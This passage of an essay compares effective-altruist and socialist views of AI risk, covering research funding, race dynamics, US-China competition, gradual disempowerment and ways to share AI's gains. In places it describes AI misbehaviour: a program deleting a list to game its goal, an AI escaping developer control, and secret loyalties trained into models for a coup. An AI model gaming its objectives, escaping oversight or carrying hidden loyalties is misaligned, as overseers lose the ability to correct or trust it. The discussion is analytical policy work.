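Whether safety funding takes money from work on present harms also depends on where that money would otherwise have gone. Open Philanthropy's other large causes included global health and farm animals, so if Moskovitz hadn't paid for alignment research, he would probably have funded malaria nets before a study of biased hiring. A government that sets aside a fixed sum for AI research, by contrast, has to divide it, and Loi and colleagues point out that the British and Canadian safety institutes now back a fund for alignment. A socialist who wants public research on AI and jobs therefore has a stronger complaint about such a budget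 than about Moskovitz's fortune.

### Where the researchers went

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) provides figures on research talent. It uses language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025.

| Papers accepted | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| AI ethics | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |
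| Everything else | 6,594 (94.9%) | 17,665 (87.6%) |

The number of papers on AI safety overtook the number on AI ethics in 2025, and Silva and Oduro argue that safety now overshadows ethics. Yet researchers published almost four times as many ethics papers in 2025 as in 2020, and ethics' share of all papers rose slightly. The share on neither subject fell, and most of those papers were ordinary work on making AI more capable. Ethics might have grown faster without the boom in safety, but if safety drew researchers from other work, far more of them were available in the rest of machine learning than in ethics.

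Very few of the safety papers were about extinction. Only 28 of the 2,182 that Silva and Oduro confirmed dealt mainly with keeping control of AI systems, systems that scheme or deceive, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological weapons. Almost three-quarters covered how models work internally, how attackers can break them, or how to train them to behave. Safety researchers publish a lot outside conferences, so these figures miss some of the work on catastrophe.

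Silva and Oduro's main concern is racism against Black people, which they regard as a catastrophe in its own right. None of the safety papers named Black communities. That is partly because of the definitions, since the study counted bias in language models as ethics unless the paper treated it mainly as a problem of frontier safety. A separate and more convincing finding is that only three of the 254 papers that focused on race described the harm in the vocabulary of safety. Some of the others found that toxicity filters and alignment training, which are supposed to make models safer, worked badly for people who speak African American English. A safety engineer who never reads the ethics literature might not find out that the filter is doing harm.

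Many of them may not read it. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined co-authorship in 6,442 papers on safety or ethics that 12 conferences published between 2020 and 2025, and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed inside one camp. About 17% of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher were connected in five steps from co-author to co-author, compared with 21.5% when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled at random.

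The links that do exist depend on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest routes between the camps. With shuffled labels the figure was still 53%, so most of the concentration comes from a handful of very prolific authors and would exist without any quarrel. The camps also overlap more than the headline figure suggests. Of the authors with at least two papers, 51% had work that matched the keywords of both fields.

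*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) found a similar pattern in full papers. It used a language model to judge how 3,555 ethics and safety papers, including unreviewed work from safety labs, dealt with the other field. About 95% didn't engage with it. Only 32 papers attacked the other field's whole approach, and ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to do so. Another 72 set the two approaches side by side, and 59 tried to bring them together. Häggström, who works mostly on safety, got the same impression from reading both literatures, where he found many ethicists telling safety researchers to be quiet but hardly any safety researchers saying the same to ethicists.

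This separation may explain why the accusation of distraction lasts, but it is not evidence of distraction, since two groups can ignore each other without competing for anything. The fields share several problems, including models that nobody can explain, unreliable benchmarks and weak oversight, but most people in each field have never worked on these problems with anyone from the other.

### Rules and the time to write them

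The evidence on regulation is the most mixed. Swoboda and colleagues point out that in 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. At the international summit that Britain held in November 2023, however, three of the four discussions of risk were on subjects related to extinction and one was on democracy, civil rights and fairness. Governments may reasonably reserve international meetings for dangers that cross borders, as they do at climate summits.

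Those examples all come from the first two years after the warnings. Silva and Oduro cite measures in California and New York in 2025 as signs that governments have since shifted their attention towards catastrophic risk. No one seems to have measured how legislators divide their time between catastrophic risk and present harm. That measurement would come closest to settling the question.

The rules that AI companies write for themselves give the distraction claim its best support. These rules usually require a developer to add safeguards or hold a model back if it can help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, or if it shows signs that people might lose control of it. Silva and Oduro point out that most companies' rules have no such trigger for discrimination, so a model that wrongly turns down Black applicants for housing would not lead to either step. Nvidia and Cohere are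 exceptions. Nvidia sends cases of large-scale unlawful discrimination to an independent ethics committee.

A company might answer that discrimination is already illegal, whereas its own framework may be the only rule it has on pathogens. That would be a decent answer if people could easily find out that a model had rejected them because of their race, but often they can't.

Politicians and companies have also used the distraction claim to push extinction off the agenda. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from cyberattacks, child abuse material and disinformation, while accepting that nobody could rule out a catastrophe. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, said current problems with AI deserved our full attention. A company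 building more powerful models has an obvious interest in promoting that opinion, just as its rivals may have an interest in talking about the distant future.

### When it is right to be distracted

Calling something a distraction implies that it deserves less attention than it gets, so Häggström thinks the distraction argument depends on whether the risk of extinction is real. Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the AI industry, calls that risk a "ghost story". If she is right, any money spent on it is wasted. But if there is even a 1% chance that AI will kill everyone, moving some attention from bias to extinction could be the right choice.

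Some people who fear extinction do talk as though nothing else matters. Silva and Oduro quote Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, as saying that once we are extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter". Those issues would indeed cease to matter if we were extinct, but that is a poor reason to neglect them now, since most people who warn of extinction think we will probably survive. Silva and Oduro also quote Hinton, who considers the replacement of humans a more serious threat than discrimination, but they leave out the end of his sentence. Häggström quotes the whole sentence, in which Hinton also says that bias and discrimination are happening now "and need to be confronted urgently".

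### How present harms could raise existential risk

A harm that AI does now might also make an existential catastrophe more likely, although the argument so far has treated present harm and extinction as rivals. There is a hint of this idea in the pause letter, whose first footnote, on the profound risks from AI, lists the stochastic parrots paper alongside Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022).

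Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen borrow the notion of an existential risk factor from Toby Ord. A risk factor might not destroy humanity's prospects by itself, but it makes a disaster that would do so more likely, or makes people less able to respond to one. A war between great powers is the standard example, because even if people survive the fighting, it could push governments to build and use worse weapons. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that several effects of existing AI work in this way, without any superintelligence. Surveillance could help a repressive government to stay in power permanently, and online manipulation could weaken the response to a pandemic. The second case runs like this:

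1. A social media company earns its money from advertising, so it trains a system to choose the posts that keep people looking.
2. Posts that make people angry or afraid hold their attention, so the system shows more of them, including false ones that hostile governments have planted.
3. People come to distrust the authorities, and politicians find it harder to compromise.
4. Somebody releases an engineered virus. Quarantines, masks and vaccines would contain it, but only if most people cooperate, and too few do.
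5. An outbreak that a more trusting society would have stopped becomes an existential catastrophe.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose such a virus has a 2% chance of appearing this century, and a society with reliable information would fail to contain it 5% of the time. The risk of catastrophe is then 2% × 5% = 0.1%. If distrust raises the chance of failure to 20%, the risk becomes 0.4%. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, that increase of 0.3 percentage points means 24 million expected deaths among the 8 billion people now alive.

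Every link in the chain can be questioned. Some people distrusted vaccines and governments long before social media, and if recommendation systems account for only a fifteenth of the increase in failures, the figure drops from 24 million to 1.6 million. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen claim only that the paths exist and don't estimate any probabilities. That is enough to show that someone who cares only about extinction can't ignore misinformation, but not that misinformation should come before alignment.

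Kasirzadeh (2024) goes further in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. She observes that people usually imagine an existential catastrophe as "decisive", a single overwhelming event such as a superintelligent system seizing control. She contrasts this with an "accumulative" risk, in which smaller harms, usually called ethical or social, build up past a critical threshold. In Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's example, manipulation makes people more vulnerable to a separate disaster, the virus, but an accumulative catastrophe may involve no separate disaster. Fraud, surveillance, dependence on a few companies and the loss of any shared source of facts could each be survivable but together leave a society unable to govern itself or recover. Gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence because institutions no longer need them, is a closely related idea.

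Accumulative risk gives effective altruists a reason to read the literature on AI ethics, but it also makes priorities harder to set. If any harm might contribute to a catastrophe, a campaigner for any cause can claim to be saving humanity. Choosing between causes would require showing which harms reinforce each other and roughly how much harm would trigger the catastrophe, and it is hard to see how anyone could find that out safely.

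People who work on present harms have their own reason to be wary of linking those harms to extinction. If a biased system deserves attention because it might contribute to extinction, it will deserve less once someone shows that it doesn't. A woman who loses her benefits because of a faulty algorithm has a complaint whether or not civilisation is at risk. Silva and Oduro would presumably not want racism to matter only as a risk factor for extinction.

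### AlgorithmWatch's alternative

Loi and colleagues show how an organisation can take long-term risks seriously without putting AGI first. They accept that future people matter and that increasingly powerful models carry both immediate and long-term risks. But they reject AGI as the sole focus because they think it treats superintelligence as inevitable. Once people believe that superintelligence is coming whatever they do, they ask how to align it and stop asking what kinds of AI they want or who should build them. This criticism fits some company executives well, but not Yudkowsky, who wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence and so can hardly think it inevitable.

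Loi and colleagues propose their own causal chain, in which violations of human rights erode democracy, which makes it harder for people to coordinate and eventually leaves society unable to deal with existential threats. They consider this about as plausible a route to collapse as misaligned AI, and suspect that longtermists neglect it because short chains are easier to model. That may well be true, though they admit that showing how common this bias is would take empirical research.

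They are less convincing when they say that the two sides can't have a real dialogue until longtermists change their methods. They argue that once longtermists count future people, no present harm can compete with extinction. That is a good objection to anyone whose case relies on counting future people, but many people who fear AI don't need to count them.

Loi and colleagues also argue that extinction is a convenient worry for investors, because their profits are safe if AI stays under control and nobody will be left to care about profits if it doesn't. This is a shrewd point about research grants and voluntary pledges, but it doesn't apply to a law that lets a regulator delay a release.

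AlgorithmWatch assesses how AI systems affect people's fundamental rights, and investigates data centres and the conditions of workers who train AI. It also tested chatbots before elections in Germany and Switzerland, and found that safeguards against misinformation failed to recognise and protect regional candidates. A regulator could test the same model for that fault and for signs that it might escape its developer's control, but the two tests need different experts and both need funding.

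## Profit and competition as causes of the risk

Effective altruists and socialists tend to differ on why a company would build something that its own chief executive says might kill everyone. Effective altruists usually say that AI companies are in a race in which each would prefer them all to slow down, but none will slow down alone because a rival would take its customers and build the dangerous system anyway. Socialists are more likely to say that the owners gain from replacing workers, while other people bear most of the risk.

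### Why neither company slows down

Game theorists call this kind of race a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies, A and B, will divide $100 billion of profit from a new generation of models. If they behave alike, each gets $50 billion. If one spends an extra year on testing while the other races ahead, the racer gets $90 billion and the careful company $10 billion. The chance of a disaster is 2% if both are careful, and each company that races adds four percentage points. A disaster would cost each company $200 billion, which is all it has. After subtracting the expected loss, the payoffs in billions of dollars are as follows, with A's first:

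| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 46, 46 | −2, 78 |
| A races | 78, −2 | 30, 30 |

A and B each make $32 billion more by racing, whatever the other does. So both race, and each makes $30 billion instead of the $46 billion it could have made if both had been careful.

The figures are invented, but companies have behaved similarly. When Microsoft added OpenAI's technology to its Bing search engine, Google declared a "code red" and rushed out its chatbot Bard. Jacobin reported in its 2024 cover story on AI that staff objected to the release and that one called Bard "a pathological liar". The article also quotes Dan Hendrycks, who said he didn't think intentions particularly mattered under such intense competition.

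### Who pays for a disaster

A socialist would ask why a disaster costs only $200 billion in this example. The table includes only the companies' losses. Racing brings a company an extra $40 billion in profit and adds four percentage points to the risk, so it pays unless a disaster would cost the company more than $1 trillion (40 billion ÷ 0.04). No company here has that much to lose, but a pandemic that began with an AI-designed virus could cost the world $10 trillion. If A and B each had to pay half of that, neither would race, even if the other did. They would do better not to build the models at all, because a 2% chance of losing $5 trillion costs $100 billion on average, twice what each stands to earn.

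Socialists argue that the dilemma exists because private owners keep the profit and can leave most of the damage to others. They want to change the payoffs, which are fixed in the race model.

This explanation works less well for extinction, because the owners would die too. Few billionaires would knowingly accept an extra 1 in 25 chance of death for another $40 billion. Those who race anyway may think the risk is much smaller, or that a rival would impose it on them whatever they did. Some may want something other than money. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, told Jacobin that some people in San Francisco would risk everyone's lives for a chance to live forever.

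It also matters who starts these companies. Suppose a hundred people can build an advanced AI and 99 of them decide it is too dangerous. The one who disagrees will build it, so the least worried person makes the decision for everyone. People who study existential risk call this the unilateralist's curse, and it would happen even if nobody made a profit.

### Lovely's argument

Garrison Lovely, the journalist who wrote the Jacobin cover story, has done a lot to develop the socialist explanation. He argued in 2024 that companies pursuing riches would keep imposing risks that "the rest of us never agreed to bear". He compared them to ExxonMobil, whose scientists had established by 1977 that its product was warming the planet. The company then lied about it.

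Lovely argues that the owners want labour they don't have to pay, and that an obedient AGI would be the ideal employee because it would never tire or need the bathroom. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in effective altruism, wrote to him that a perfectly efficient market economy would end up without people, because humans are "very inefficient creatures for making money". A Marxist could have made the same remark. Lovely ended the article by describing the conflict as "capitalism versus humanity".

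Lovely soon qualified this, conceding quite a lot to the race model. He told Robinson in an interview, *What Harms Will AI Cause, and What Can We Do About Them?*, that competition between companies had driven many of the dangerous practices of recent years, but that the deeper cause was competition in general, including between countries.

In his 2026 book *Obsolete*, Lovely describes AGI as a machine that "produces labor itself". Looms and tractors let owners replace some workers, but the owners still needed people, who take years to raise and educate. AGI would remove that limit, and Lovely calls the project an "inequality engine" because it uses investors' money to put other people out of work. As evidence of the companies' intentions, he quotes OpenAI's definition of AGI as a system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

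The definition is good evidence that OpenAI wants to build systems that outperform human workers, but weaker evidence that profit is the reason. OpenAI published it in 2018, when it was still a nonprofit, and didn't create its for-profit arm until the following year.

Lovely argues in *Help me launch Obsolete*, a post for effective altruists, that they define the alignment problem too narrowly. They ask how to make a system do what its makers want, and sometimes what the makers ought to want, but a laboratory could solve that technical problem completely and still put everyone out of work. Lovely adds an economic problem, that unregulated companies will do only as much alignment as helps them compete, and a geopolitical one, that governments invoke foreign enemies, "often cynically", and so bring about the race they warn of.

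His answer is to stop. He admits that he looked for a while for milder proposals that wouldn't make him seem naive. He changed his mind partly because of his research on the Nuclear Freeze, the 1980s mass campaign that he credits with turning Ronald Reagan towards arms control.

Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), a review of the book published on 8 September, opens with a software engineer whose colleagues now respond to any hard problem by asking why he doesn't "just give it to Claude". He still has his job and doesn't mind getting the solution, but he dislikes no longer being treated as an authority. The reviewer says Lovely treats obsolescence as a problem of political economy, whereas other recent books start with workers. According to the reviewer, the companies have been remarkably open about wanting to do away with human labour, which Lovely can point to in support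 of the claim that a tiny group is trying to make everyone obsolete, even if that claim might sound paranoid. The magazine presents the book as an alternative to choosing between utopia and apocalypse, but one that would require constraining the industry's power.

The race model does not account for the engineer's complaint. If A and B agreed to test their AI systems for another year, the systems might be much less likely to cause a disaster, but the engineer's colleagues would still ask Claude.

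### Is capitalism already a misaligned superintelligence?

In *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, Lovely says left-wing friends tell him that capitalism is "the real misaligned superintelligence", which he doesn't find very reassuring. Some people in AI safety also take the comparison seriously. The AI Objectives Institute, a research lab, studies capitalism and AI as examples of systems that optimise for the wrong thing.

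The comparison works best for goals. Developers train a model to get a high score, which stands in for what they want. Markets reward a company for profit, which stands in, very roughly, for making things that people value. Both the model and the company can get the reward without doing the job. One program that was meant to remove the sorting errors from a list deleted the list. A factory can increase its profits by making better paint, but also by dumping its waste in a river.

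Companies can also be hard to stop. Lovely replies to people who say we could just unplug a dangerous AI that it would probably be the most valuable thing in existence, and that it might be easier to unplug the New York Stock Exchange. OpenAI's board, which had a legal duty to humanity rather than to investors, fired Sam Altman on a Friday in November 2023. Microsoft offered jobs to all of OpenAI's employees, and most of them threatened to accept. The employees were also about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. By early Wednesday Altman was back, and most of the directors who had removed him soon lost their seats. Later reporting suggested that the board acted because it distrusted Altman and not because of an immediate danger, so this didn't really test whether a board could stop an unsafe model. But the directors probably wouldn't have found it much easier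 to stop one.

Companies, however, move slowly. A board meets every few weeks, a factory takes years to build, and governments have usually had time to respond, though they have often responded late. A superintelligent AI might do in an afternoon what takes a company a year, and could copy itself as many times as its computers allowed. Capitalism also has no single plan. For example, oil companies and insurers want different climate policies, and a campaigner can use one against the other.

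Companies need workers and living customers. The left has won most of its victories over capital, including the eight-hour day, by using companies' need for workers. An AI that had escaped human control and could run its own power stations would need neither workers nor customers.

Companies already do harm even though their reliance on human workers restrains them, and AI could remove that restraint. This makes the analogy more worrying than the people who use it to dismiss AI risk seem to realise. Markus Anderljung of GovAI, an AI safety think tank, told Lovely that people who worry about capitalism now should worry even more about an economy run largely by AI systems trained to maximise profit.

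The analogy doesn't show that private ownership alone is at fault. When Soviet planners set factories targets by weight, the factories made needlessly heavy goods. In any large organisation that rewards people for meeting a target, people can meet it while achieving little else.

### Would a state-run project be safer?

Nationalising the AI companies is a useful test of whether profit or competition is the main cause of the danger, because it removes private owners without necessarily removing rivals. It should help a great deal if the main cause is profit, but if it is competition, nationalisation should help only as far as it reduces the number of competitors.

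The Cold War supports the race model. The Soviet Union had no shareholders, yet it and the United States each built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads.

The Manhattan Project is hard to explain fully by either profit or competition. The US government started building an atomic bomb because it feared that Hitler would get one first. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, points out in a reply to Lovely that this reason disappeared once it was clear that neither Germany nor Japan had a serious rival project. The scientists carried on, although they had no competitor and no shareholders. The continuing war with Japan is part of the explanation, but people who have a budget and a nearly finished weapon may carry on largely for that reason.

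Public ownership could still end a race within one country, because a single owner of A and B would make $92 billion by being careful with both and only $60 billion by racing them against each other. But a private monopolist would have the same incentive. Public ownership has an advantage over a private monopoly only if the government also considers the harm to everyone else, and a government that fears a foreign rival may not.

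### What happened to the companies with a mission

The three leading AI companies of 2024, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, all began as independent organisations with a mission. The race model predicts that such companies will drift away from their ideals because they must keep up with less careful rivals. The socialist account predicts the same drift, but because their investors will eventually insist on a return.

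DeepMind's history fits the socialist account better. By 2017 its founders, who had sold the company to Google, were so worried about what Google would do with their inventions that they tried to break away. Google gave them and their staff better pay and more shares, and they stayed. This was five years before ChatGPT led Google to rush out Bard to compete.

OpenAI's history is harder to interpret, because pressure from either rivals or investors could have led it to put products ahead of safety. Altman said in 2021 that its founders had been very nervous about an incentive for unlimited profit. In July 2023 the company set up a team to work out how to align superintelligent AI and promised the team 20% of the computing power it then had. As Lovely told Robinson, the team was gone within a year, and it reportedly never received the full 20%. One of its leaders complained on leaving that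 safety had come second to products.

Profit and competition may often act together. A developer at one of the leading companies told Lovely that its leaders wanted profit mainly as a way to raise money, because they expected AI to make money unnecessary. But investors, the developer said, then pressed for profit. Competition makes the research so expensive that only investors can pay for it, and the company then has to satisfy them.

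Military contracts also test a company's principles. At the start of 2024, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all opposed military use of their AI. Jacobin's *How Big Tech Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Bombs* (2026) reports that all four had changed their positions within a year, and attributes the change to the prospect of lavish Pentagon funding.

### Who profits from a race with China?

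The historian Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled AI races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the United States and China. Lovely claims that American companies profit from the second race and that it isn't inevitable.

There is plenty of evidence that American technology companies use the race with China to resist regulation and seek government money. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recalls that Mark Zuckerberg jogged around Tiananmen Square in 2016 to court the Chinese government, then warned the US Senate in 2018 that restricting facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official concluded that this was just a sales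 pitch. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* makes the general argument from the left, calling the race a "critical asset" that wins American AI companies their government's patronage.

Lovely set out the second claim in November 2024 in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, an article in his newsletter, Obsolete. It examines a report by a commission that advises Congress. The commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI, and one of its members said that China was racing towards it. Lovely found no evidence for this in the report's 793 pages. The claim reminded him of the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American hawks warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. The Soviet Union turned out to have four intercontinental missiles, while the United States had dozens.

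Lovely didn't claim to know that China wasn't racing, but later evidence mostly supports him. Transformer reported in 2026 that China's main AI plan never mentions AGI and focuses on spreading AI through ordinary industries. The five-year plan published that March says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI, and the government hasn't assembled the computing power a national project would need.

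That is evidence about the Chinese government more than about Chinese companies. The heads of several, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have said they want to build AGI, and they don't need a state plan to try. The NonZero Newsletter cites an estimate that America leads by seven months. With a lead that short, an American company that paused for a year could fall behind a Chinese one even if nobody in the Chinese government thought of it as a race.

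Effective altruists have been on both sides of this argument. Some helped write the policy that Lovely criticises. Open Philanthropy funded two think tanks, CSET and RAND, that shaped the Biden administration's thinking on China. Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford, was among the officials behind the 2022 restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic has called for tighter ones. Supporters of these restrictions hope that a big enough lead would give American companies time to be careful. Yet Transformer, which attacks the whole idea of the race, discloses that it gets most of its money from Open Philanthropy. And in 2023 Helen Toner, a researcher close to the movement who sat on OpenAI's board, joined two colleagues in arguing that Chinese developers relied so much on published foreign research that an American slowdown would probably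 slow them too.

Lovely doubts that a country that had organised everything around speed would use its lead to slow down. Gwern questions what the winner would do with a year's advantage, since China would start its own crash programme as soon as it saw that AGI was possible. The United States would then have to sabotage or bomb the programme, bargain with China or watch it catch up. NonZero adds that a growing American lead would give China more reason to strike first. These are strong objections to a plan that depends on winning, though a government might still prefer a year's lead to a delay of the same length.

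The chip trade helps to separate the two explanations, because profit and rivalry conflict there. The chipmaker Nvidia calls the restrictions on sales to China "misguided", and a trade group that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has also resisted tighter ones. The Biden administration restricted sales anyway, which is hard to explain if American policy simply follows profit. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes how Donald Trump later allowed Nvidia to resume selling some chips to China, which angered many security experts. That decision suited Nvidia well, but Trump's adviser David Sacks also had a strategic argument for it, that Chinese AI running on American chips was better than China learning to make its own.

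### Limits that bind everyone

The two explanations lead to the same first remedy, binding limits on all developers. In the payoff table, a fine of more than $32 billion for racing would make each company better off being careful, whatever the other did. Both would then make $46 billion instead of $30 billion. A socialist would also want the fine to reflect the damage to everyone else, and might then ask who should own the companies.

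If the race model fully explained the behavior of AI companies, they would welcome such a law, but their record is mixed at best. In May 2023 Altman asked Congress to regulate AI, but he also lobbied in Brussels and briefly threatened to leave the European Union if its rules were too strict. A company that opposes a law binding on everyone may doubt that it would bind foreign rivals, or it may expect to win the race. If A thought it would get 80% of the profit even when both companies raced, it would expect to make $60 billion by racing, more than the $46 billion it could get from mutual caution. A would then have no dilemma, and trust between the companies would not persuade it to slow down. A socialist probably wouldn't misjudge a company like that, but effective altruists could if they assume that every developer secretly wants a general slowdown.

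No other country's law can bind a Chinese company in China. Lovely told Robinson that domestic rules should lead to an agreement between the United States and China, and only then to a wider one. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants a "symmetric treaty" that would put AI hardware into a limited number of data centres under international supervision, so that no government or army could build superintelligence either. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) oppose such agreements in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* and stress how much AI could add to a state's power.

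Lovely called his own proposal utopian "in some sense". Robinson objected that the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on arms control at the height of the Cold War. Lovely replied that by the end of the Cold War people widely believed that nobody could win a nuclear war, but many American and Chinese officials may still think that somebody could win a race to superintelligence. If they thought the most likely result was a system that neither country could control, they would have much less reason to race.

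## Who should own AI and share its gains

Suppose the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and researchers use the time to solve the problem of control, so that AI does exactly what its owners tell it to do. A socialist would still ask who the owners are, even though an effective altruist who has worked on alignment for ten years might reasonably feel that the job is done.

It helps to treat control over AI and the division of power among people as separate questions:

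| | A few people hold power | Many people share power |
|---|---|---|
| People control AI | Success if control is all you want, failure for socialists | Success for both |
| Nobody controls AI | Failure for both: a few owners race and lose control | Failure for both: everyone has a powerful model and nobody can correct it |

Someone on the left who thinks loss of control is a fantasy cares only about who owns AI, while many of the effective altruists who first worked on AI cared mostly about whether people could keep control of it. They had a decent reason, since ownership would hardly matter if AI killed everyone.

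But a method for controlling AI is as useful to a tyrant as to a democracy. If a few people used obedient AI to make their rule permanent, humanity would lose most of its prospects even if nobody died, and the usual definition of an existential catastrophe includes such a loss. So effective altruists should also fear the outcome in the top-left cell, at least in its worst form.

Effective altruists and socialists are more likely to disagree about concentrated ownership of AI if it leaves everyone comfortable. Suppose five companies own all the AI, do nearly all the work and pay everyone on earth $50,000 a year. Someone who judges outcomes by wellbeing might call this the best thing that ever happened. A socialist would call the money an allowance, because nobody could make the companies keep paying it.

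### Losing leverage without a takeover

Some researchers close to effective altruism have moved towards the socialist's worry. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state even if no AI rebels or suddenly becomes much more capable.

Kulveit and colleagues think these institutions serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The institutions also need people, which Kulveit and colleagues consider more important but harder to notice, because every economy so far has needed them. About 60% of American national income has gone to workers for over a century. Workers spend most of it, so companies make money largely by selling people what they want. Governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and Kulveit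 and colleagues think this is partly why states built schools and extended the vote.

If AI does most jobs better and more cheaply, companies that keep their staff will lose customers to competitors that replace theirs with AI. Employers must also pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people but nothing comparable for software, which makes replacing people more attractive. Workers will have less reason to learn a skill that AI will soon have, so fewer of them will be able to compete with it.

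The same thing could happen to a government. If it gets 80% of its revenue from taxes tied to people's work, a general strike would soon bankrupt it. If it later gets that 80% in equal parts from five AI companies, a general strike would cost it little, but it would lose 16% of its revenue if one company moved abroad. Ministers might still hold elections, but they would probably respond to the companies before they responded to voters.

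In this story, society moves from the top row of the table to the bottom one without any AI disobeying anyone, so making each system obedient would not prevent the shift. Money alone would not be enough either, because a basic income might keep people fed without restoring their influence over decisions. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which people live well on shares or a basic income but decide less and less. In a worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until they can't afford necessities.

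*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume AI progress will continue uninterrupted while people are gradually disempowered. That assumption may not hold, because people who lose their jobs can still vote for a politician who promises to interrupt the progress. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture before voters do this. Norway is a partial counterexample, since it has relied partly on oil income for decades and is still a democracy. But it was a democracy before it found the oil, and it still needs Norwegians to work.

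Socialists might object to Kulveit and colleagues' claim that today's institutions are "fairly aligned" with what people want, although Kulveit and colleagues don't mean that the institutions are just. Many on the left would say that employers and governments conceded decent pay and the vote only under pressure. If so, gradual disempowerment is more plausible, because employers who never cared about their workers would have no reason to keep paying people they no longer needed.

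### Coups that need fewer people

A small group could also use AI to seize power. In 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, the Oxford research organisation where MacAskill also works, described three ways this might happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person. Someone inside an AI company could train a secret loyalty into models that the army later uses. Or a company's leaders could keep for themselves a model far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

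If a coup needs 1,000 accomplices and each has a 1% chance of giving it away, the chance that all keep quiet is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. If AI does most of the work and the plotters need only 20 people, the chance is 0.99^20, or about 82%. Real conspirators don't make up their minds independently, so the exact figures mean little, but a plot with fewer human accomplices is clearly harder to stop.

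The obvious protections include checking models for hidden loyalties, training them to refuse illegal orders and making sure no single office controls the best ones. Socialists could support all of these and still think them too narrow, because a company whose AI outcompeted every other business could legally buy most of what it wanted.

### Why job loss is a question of justice

Economists often treat job loss as a cost that the winners can cover. If a new AI system earns its owners $140 billion and displaced workers lose $40 billion, the owners can repay those workers in full and still be $100 billion better off. In practice, owners seldom do this voluntarily. Socialists also think workers have a claim on the gains, whether or not they are in need.

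Bernie Sanders bases the claim on where AI came from, arguing in June 2026 that it rests on "the collective knowledge of humanity", including what tens of millions of people had created. Matt Bruenig's think tank, People's Policy Project (2026), summarises Sanders's reasoning: AI companies train their models on material that everyone else produced, so they will make windfall gains unless they pay for it.

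This justifies some payment, but it is hard to say how much. A doctor also learns from books that other people wrote, and few would say she owes those people half her income. AI companies also used the work of people outside the United States. If people deserve a share because AI companies used their work, a woman in Nairobi who labels violent text has a better claim than an American who has never written anything online. Sanders's plan would pay only the American.

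A better argument is about bargaining power. If workers have had a share of the economy's income mainly because employers needed them, people whom AI replaces lose that power as well as their wages. Severance pay makes up for some of the lost wages but doesn't restore the power. This gives socialists a good reason to demand a say in who owns AI, including in Nairobi.

### Five ways to share the gains

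| Remedy | How it works | Who would control it | Effect on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | A company promises part of any enormous future profit | The company, unless a court enforces the promise | Almost none |
| Sovereign wealth fund | AI companies hand half their stock to the public | A commission whose members the president nominates | Could block dangerous decisions if it wanted to |
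| Token tax | Companies pay for each piece of text their models process | The legislature | Discourages use, whether or not a model is dangerous |
| Nationalisation | The state owns and runs the companies | The government of the day | Could end a race at home but concentrates power |
| Worker bargaining | Unions negotiate over how employers use AI | Workers and employers | Small, except inside AI companies |

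The windfall clause came from effective altruism. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and several colleagues connected with Oxford proposed that AI companies promise to give away part of any extremely large profit, and that they do so before anyone knew which of them would succeed. An early promise has a low expected cost because the company probably won't have to keep it.

Suppose a company promises to share half of any annual profit above 1% of world output, a threshold of about $1.2 trillion. If it made $2 trillion, it would owe $400 billion. Google's parent company, which made $129 billion in 2025, would owe nothing. Neither would a company that made $1 trillion by putting millions of people out of work. A company with profits above the threshold might also be powerful enough to refuse to pay. One advantage over most of the left's proposals is that the money could go to people in any country.

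Sanders wants to take the stock now. Newsday reports that his bill would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, on AI companies once they reach $200 million in annual AI sales. A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list provided by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Companies with other businesses, such as Google, would have to split off their AI operations.

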